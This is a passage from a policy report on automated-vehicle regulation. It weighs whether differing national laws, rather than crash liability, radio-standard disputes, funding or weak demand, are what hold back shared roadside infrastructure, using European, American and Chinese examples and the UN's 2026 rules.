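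*Contracts* work well between companies that deal with each other regularly. A road authority can require its data supplier to meet a set level of accuracy and to pay if it doesn't. But participants in the same workshop, which had only six members, said American data contracts can contain so many protective clauses that companies avoid using the data for fear of lawsuits. The US Department of Transportation's *Implement Operational Strategies to Mitigate CAV Liability Risks* (2024) recommends requiring insurance for specific vehicle functions and sending disputes to specialised adjudicators.

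Immunity protects public budgets and may persuade cautious authorities to install roadside units, but it also removes a financial reason to keep their cameras clean. A cap on damages limits an authority's losses while still leaving it some of that incentive.

*Shared insurance* is the best of the five for the pedestrian, because she would receive her 400,000 euros without having to find out which company made the mistake. To keep an incentive for care, the insurer would need good evidence of who caused the most crashes so that it could charge them more. ISO calls for an "audit trail" for this purpose in its report. The recorder that UN rules require in some level 3 cars does not have to log messages from the road. If both the roadside unit and the car kept a signed, timestamped copy of each message, investigators could tell whether the all-clear was already false when the unit sent it or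 had gone out of date by the time the car used it.

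## Whether differing national laws hold back shared road infrastructure

A roadside unit that can see behind a parked van is most useful if cars of every make can receive its warnings, whichever country they come from. Many politicians and companies argue that differing national laws prevent this kind of sharing. Their argument has three premises:

1. The rules for automated vehicles differ from one country to another.
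2. The differences deter people who would otherwise build or use shared road infrastructure.
3. They hold it back more than other causes do, such as cost or disputes over radio technology.

The conclusion follows only if all three are true. People who make the argument also tend to conflate vehicles with infrastructure without noticing. For example, according to Logistikauudised's *Taristuminister* (2026), Estonia's infrastructure minister, Kuldar Leis, complained in September that fragmented rules were slowing the development of self-driving vehicles. A city could have thousands of driverless taxis and no roadside units, or the reverse, so a law that delays one need not delay the other.

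### Four layers of rules

Countries agree on some of the rules for automated vehicles much more than on others.

| Layer | What it decides | How far countries agree in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic treaties | Whether a vehicle may travel without a human driver | Widely on the principle, but each country sets its own conditions |
| Vehicle approval | Whether a type of vehicle is safe enough to sell | On a common UN text, though only some countries accept each other's approvals |
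| Permits | Whether a company may run tests or carry passengers and goods on particular roads | Very little |
| Liability | Who pays after a crash | Very little, as the junction crash showed |

The main traffic treaty is the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34 bis, an amendment that took effect in July 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on operating such vehicles. The article applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so legal permission for a lorry to drive itself in Austria does not extend to Italy.

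The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a weak explanation for delays. The United States and Japan never joined it and belong instead to a 1949 convention, which also assumes that vehicles have drivers. Both countries allow driverless services anyway, and Waymo expanded across the United States without an amendment to the 1949 convention.

Permits vary far more between countries. A company that wants to run the same robotaxi in Munich, London and Zagreb has to satisfy three sets of authorities, and a city may add its own taxi rules. Euronews (2026) reports that differences in areas such as test permits, approval procedures, and road and data requirements have made it hard for companies to launch services across European borders. The European Union has no single law on self-driving vehicles. *Autonomous vehicles*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes several legal instruments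 that have to work together, including the AI Act.

Countries have moved closest together on vehicle approval. EU governments already vote jointly on some new systems. According to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety campaign group, they may vote on 15 December on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. It is a level 2 system, so it still needs a human driver.

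### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because the countries involved belong to two different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the two sets of rules are identical but have different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
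|---|---|---|
| Agreement it belongs to | 1958, with 62 parties | 1998 |
| Who voted for it | More than half of the parties, unanimously | 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Mutual recognition | Yes | No |
| What a country does with it | Accepts vehicles that another party has approved | Decides whether and how to write it into national law |

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some very small four-wheeled vehicles, according to the regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Once it takes effect, a maker that wins approval for a driverless car in one participating country can sell it in the others without another technical approval. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* puts it about a month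 after the vote, but new regulations under the 1958 agreement usually take at least six months to come into force, so January is more plausible for No. 185.

Both instruments require a maker to have an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to retirement. The maker must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, the maker must monitor how the vehicles perform and report to the authorities. According to UN News, the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human.

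*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, explains that the maker's main document is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The draft set general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical thresholds, so two careful authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

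That flexibility makes mutual recognition depend on trust. At a January meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Swiss delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that only receive another country's approval. The British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A small country can therefore admit driverless cars without its own team of specialists, but it depends on the judgement of whichever authority the maker chose. Makers may prefer an authority with a reputation for leniency.

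The United States and China remain outside this system. American makers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Sidley notes that the global regulation does not by itself change American law, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it. China has written a national rule that follows the draft but adds more detailed provisions. A Chinese maker still needs separate approval to sell in Europe, though it can reuse much of the evidence.

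Mutual recognition of vehicles does not cover services. A car approved by the Dutch authority could go on sale in Spain, but its operator might still need a taxi licence and permission to use particular streets. The car would also have to follow Spanish traffic rules, so its maker might have to extend its operating conditions and test it in Spain.

Neither instrument determines who pays after a crash, so the pedestrian's claims in the junction crash would not change in Germany or California. The rules could still help her because they require every automated vehicle to record safety-relevant data. Sidley reports that the draft also required a standard format for the data and an explanation of how to read it. A lawyer in any country could then compare the car's behaviour with that of a competent human driver.

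National rules on vehicle approval are converging, but those on permits and liability still differ widely. It is therefore important to know which of these differences are supposed to hold back shared road infrastructure.

### Whom the differences deter

A roadside unit stays in one country, and the authority that installs it needs permission from that country's government and answers to its courts. Differences between French and German law therefore give a French road authority no reason to avoid installing units, but uncertainty in French law can deter it. The Texas agencies and European road authorities described earlier worried about what they might owe for a wrong warning, and they would have the same worry if every country had the same unclear law.

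Differing laws matter more to companies whose vehicles or services operate in many countries. Suppose permits, legal advice and local tests cost a robotaxi company 2 million euros in each new country. That adds 2,000 euros per taxi in a country where it runs 1,000 taxis, but 40,000 euros per taxi where it runs only 50, which may be enough to keep the company away. Its cars then won't connect to the roadside units there, so differing laws can reduce demand for shared infrastructure even though they don't stop anyone from building it.

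Small countries have complained the most strongly. *From Pilots to Real Life* (2026) is a draft letter from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia to the European Commission, which Estonia registered on 29 June. It compares more than 450,000 robotaxi rides a week in the United States and over 250,000 in China with about 35 pilot projects in Europe. (The American figure was soon too low. Waymo's September total for California alone works out at about 357,000 a week.) The ministers call fragmented national rules on ride-hailing and on-demand passenger services "the first obstacle". They object to price controls, caps on licences, minimum ride requirements and operating rules that make services inefficient.

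The letter never mentions liability for crashes. That doesn't prove liability is unimportant, because the ministers were asking for a single market in passenger services, and compensation law is usually another ministry's responsibility. But they described several kinds of rule in detail, and if a company had stayed out of Estonia for fear of its liability law, they would have had an obvious extra example. Estonia also has a commercial interest in blaming taxi rules, since the ride-hailing company Bolt is based in Tallinn.

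By the start of December, seven EU countries (Austria, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain) had made a similar request to the Commission for harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles, according to 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome*, an Albanian news report. Only Spain has more than 20 million people, which fits the arithmetic above.

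Ordinary cars offer another reason to doubt that differing liability laws are the main deterrent. They have crossed European borders for about a century, although an injured pedestrian's rights differ from country to country. Courts normally apply the law of the country where the injury happened. Under the green card system, which dates from around 1950, insurers cooperate so that someone injured by a visiting driver can claim locally. A pedestrian hit by a German robotaxi on a Dutch street could rely on much the same arrangements. An insurer would find it harder to estimate the risk of the robotaxi's software than to look up the Dutch rules.

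The United States provides a rough test. Waymo has expanded into cities in several states, including Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Nevada and Texas, even though these states' liability laws differ, including in how they treat a careless victim. However, the company operates separately in each metropolitan area, so its growth is weaker evidence about vehicles that have to cross a border on every trip.

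Permits have had a clearer effect in America. For years California barred heavy lorries from running without a driver, while Texas allowed them. The American developer Aurora started its commercial driverless lorry service between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Companies start where the law allows them to operate, so differences in permits can delay a service by years, while differences in who pays after a crash usually change the insurance premium.

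### Europe's cross-border testbeds

The European Union's main response has been a plan for large test areas that span several countries. On 8 June 2026, 18 member states signed a declaration of intent, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). Portugal, Slovakia, Spain and Norway joined in September, bringing the total to 22 (The Brussels Times, *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership*, 2026). Latvia, which had helped write the letter about taxi rules, was not among them.

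The EU's plan for cross-border testing of autonomous vehicles mainly addresses permits and approvals. Xinhua's *Portugal to join EU cross-border autonomous vehicle testing network* (2026) says the aim is a zone where vehicles can cross borders without a separate authorisation in each state. Under the Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a note for transport ministers, one group of officials will look for common criteria for admitting vehicles to the test areas and will "strive for mutual recognition of approvals". Another will coordinate projects in public transport, freight and logistics, including how to finance them. The note does not mention liability.

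In March 2017, 29 European countries signed a letter of intent in Rome to cooperate on cross-border tests of automated driving. The EU then funded three trials of connected and automated driving over 5G networks, one where France, Germany and Luxembourg meet, one on the route from Bologna to Munich, and one at the Spanish–Portuguese and Greek–Turkish borders.

A central problem in those trials was keeping the car's data connection alive when it left one country's mobile network and joined the next. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during a ten-second loss of connection. Harmonised liability law would not have solved this problem. The teams ran trials under several national legal systems, but they used only a few test vehicles and had government support that an ordinary company could not count on.

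Funding also limits shared road infrastructure. The Commission's first supporting measure is 20 million euros for digital infrastructure for automated driving, under a call planned for June 2026. General Motors spent several hundred times as much on Cruise. Split equally among the 18 original signatories, the Commission's money would come to about 1.1 million euros each. If buying and installing a camera and a roadside unit cost 50,000 euros per junction, which is a guess, the full 20 million would equip 400 junctions.

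Portugal provides some evidence that legal permission to test matters. Its law allowing tests on public roads took effect earlier in 2026, and by September several companies had asked the transport authority for preliminary meetings about licences, according to Xinhua. But Portugal had previously lacked a law of its own, so its experience does not show whether differences between national laws hold companies back. A company that wants to test in Lisbon needs Portuguese permission whether or not the Spanish rules are the same.

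Cities don't seem to be waiting for harmonisation. The European Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities* reports 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships that want autonomous passenger services. An expression of interest requires little commitment, and some may never lead to a service, but they suggest that a lack of willing cities is not the obstacle.

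### What rival explanations predict

Nobody has measured how much of the delay each cause accounts for, but the explanations lead to different predictions, which can be checked against what happened.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Differing national laws | Shared infrastructure spreads inside large countries and stops at their borders |
| Unsettled crash liability | Driverless fleets stall, because they face the largest claims |
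| Disputes over radio technology | Investment stops whenever the choice of radio is in doubt |
| Lack of money | Equipment appears where governments pay for it and hardly anywhere else |
| Little need | Driverless fleets grow without the infrastructure |

### The European radio dispute

The European Union came close to common rules for vehicle radio in March 2019, when the European Commission adopted an act on C-ITS messages. The act specified how equipment had to work so that a car from one country could understand a roadside unit in another, and how both would prove that their messages were genuine. It did not require anyone to install the equipment.

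The act relied on a Wi-Fi-based radio for short-range messages. Volkswagen and Renault supported this choice because the technology was ready. BMW, Deutsche Telekom and others preferred a newer radio from the mobile phone industry, which they expected to develop along with 5G. A car with one type of radio can't receive messages from the other, so a roadside unit would need both to serve every car.

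In July 2019 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, blocked the act. Opponents mainly objected that it favoured one technology. A year later the Commission reserved radio spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz for road safety messages without choosing between the two technologies.

The governments and companies in this episode were arguing about radios. BMW and Volkswagen would still have wanted different equipment if every member state had already had identical laws on liability and permits. A supporter of the claim could call the episode a case of national differences holding infrastructure back, because national governments did prevent a common European rule.

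Some carmakers and road operators also carried on despite the failure. Volkswagen put the Wi-Fi-based radio into its new Golf as standard equipment in Europe. Austria's motorway company installed compatible roadside units, and its German counterpart fitted transmitters to the trailers that protect roadworks. Road operators in many European countries have worked through the C-Roads project since 2016 to make their messages compatible. BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, among others, exchange data about hazards such as icy roads with several governments under a common agreement.

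These projects share equipment or data between makers and countries, and none waited for the countries to agree on who pays after a crash. The projects mostly warn human drivers, who remain responsible for how they respond. Road operators might be more cautious about messages that make a driverless car brake or drive on.

### American pilots inside one country

Differing national laws are probably not the main obstacle to shared road infrastructure, because it has not done well even in the United States, which has one radio regulator, one federal road safety agency and a very large car market. The federal government reserved radio spectrum for vehicle communication as early as 1999.

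In 2015 the US Department of Transportation chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming for connected-vehicle pilots, and spent more than $40 million on them. New York's pilot equipped about 3,000 vehicles and several hundred roadside locations. The radios worked, but no nationwide network followed. Each pilot stayed within one state, so differences between jurisdictions could hardly have affected it.

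In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, the American radio regulator, gave more than half of the reserved spectrum to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It kept the rest for the mobile industry's type of radio, which meant the pilots' Wi-Fi-based equipment would become obsolete. The federal government had proposed requiring radios in all new cars at the start of 2017, but the proposal stalled and the government withdrew it in 2023.

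Toyota's decision is the most direct evidence of what deters a company from installing these radios. In 2018 it announced that it would fit the Wi-Fi-based radio to its American cars from 2021. A year later it suspended the plan, saying it needed more commitment from other carmakers and government support in protecting the spectrum. A company may keep quiet about its fear of lawsuits, as carmakers may have done when they gave up level 3 systems. But Toyota's stated reasons fit the events, because the regulator did take the spectrum away.

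Liability had some influence in New York, where the team removed exact times and places from the recorded driving data, partly so that nobody could match it with a crash report and use it against a driver. This protected participants but made the data less useful for studying crashes. The worry was about ordinary American lawsuits and insurance claims, which would exist even if every country had the same laws.

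### China's roadside pilots

China has gone furthest in building roadside equipment with public money. Its government chose the mobile industry's radio technology in 2018, which avoided the European dispute. In July 2024 five ministries selected 20 cities and groups of cities for projects that connect vehicles, roads and cloud computers. By official count, the country had already installed more than 8,700 roadside units.

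China's ministries asked for projects with the same architecture, common standards and services that work together, which suggests that earlier local projects were not compatible. Although China has a single national government, its cities bought different systems from different suppliers, and a car that could use the equipment in one city could not necessarily use it in the next. Fragmentation can therefore come from local purchasing as well as from differing national laws.

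Chinese cities also have different liability rules, as the comparison of Shenzhen, Beijing and Wuhan showed, so China is not a perfect test of the effects of uniform law. But it does show the importance of money, because governments built roadside units on a large scale where they were willing to pay for them, without first settling who would be liable for a wrong message.

Chinese robotaxis do not seem to need roadside equipment. Pony.ai runs driverless cars in Zagreb, far from any Chinese roadside network, which suggests that it designed them to rely mainly on their own sensors and maps.

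### Fleets that grow without roadside units

The growth of driverless fleets is the strongest evidence against crash liability being the main obstacle to shared road infrastructure. Travel Tomorrow (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's figure of 8,000 driverless cars in some 25 cities in 2025. The companies that run these cars take on more legal risk than any supplier of roadside equipment, because their software makes every driving decision. They have kept adding cars while courts and parliaments are still working out the rules.

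The same growth weakens the case for shared infrastructure. Without help from roadside equipment, Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Roadside units could still reveal the hidden pedestrian in the junction crash, but each company has to compare that benefit with the gains from better sensors or lower speeds beside vans, which work on every street. Waymo's detailed maps also give it an advantage over competitors, so it has little commercial reason to share them.

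ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* takes the opposite view. ERTICO, a partnership of companies and public bodies that promotes connected transport, argues that the new UN rules make fast V2X links more important because they require continuous monitoring and reporting of events. But a car can send its reports to the maker over an ordinary mobile connection. The rules create a need for data links, but few of these reports would need a roadside unit at the junction.

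Even companies that want shared infrastructure have a reason to wait for others. Two cars can warn each other only if both have compatible radios. If equipped cars are spread evenly, both cars have radios in 1% of encounters when 10% of cars are equipped, and in 25% when half are. The benefit of roadside units depends on both the share of cars that can receive their signals and the share of junctions that have them, so 10% of each also gives 1% coverage. If the reduction in serious crashes estimated in the Queensland pilot grows in proportion to the number of equipped vehicles, equipping the first 10% would reduce serious crashes by only 1.3% to 2%.

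Early buyers therefore pay nearly the full cost for a small part of the benefit. Carmakers have little reason to fit radios until road authorities install roadside units, and vice versa. Governments can break this deadlock by paying for one side, as China has done, or by requiring equipment in new cars, as the United States proposed and then abandoned. Harmonised laws would not break it, but a common radio standard would make it easier to break because each new unit would serve every equipped car.

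Unsettled liability gives road authorities another reason not to take part. An authority that expects a hundred connected cars a day gains little from broadcasting an all-clear, and even a small chance of a lawsuit may outweigh that benefit. With 10,000 cars a day, the same legal risk might seem worth taking. Liability matters most when the benefit is small, so it would matter less if the other problems were solved.

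### Driverless freight across borders

The claim is strongest for long-distance lorries. Unlike a robotaxi, which rarely leaves its city, a lorry between Rotterdam and Munich crosses a border on every trip. If Germany allowed it to run without a driver and the Netherlands did not, the operator would need a driver for the Dutch part of the route, who would get in or out near the border. That would remove some of the savings, and a company might decide to use a driver for the whole route.

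An automated lorry crossing between the Netherlands and Germany would need an approved operating area and a technical supervisor on the German side, while Dutch law might require a different arrangement for remote staff. Roadside units along the motorway would have to send signals the lorry can receive. If one country closed a lane by digital message, the lorry's software would have to determine whether that message was binding there. In this case permits, traffic rules and shared equipment depend on one another, and a company can't avoid the differences by choosing the easier country.

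Under Regulation No. 185, mutual recognition would spare the maker a second technical approval. The testbeds could also remove the need for a second operating permit if the participating countries turn their declaration into binding decisions. A shared liability rule would be less urgent, since the lorry's insurer could price a route through two legal systems, as insurers already do for lorries with drivers.
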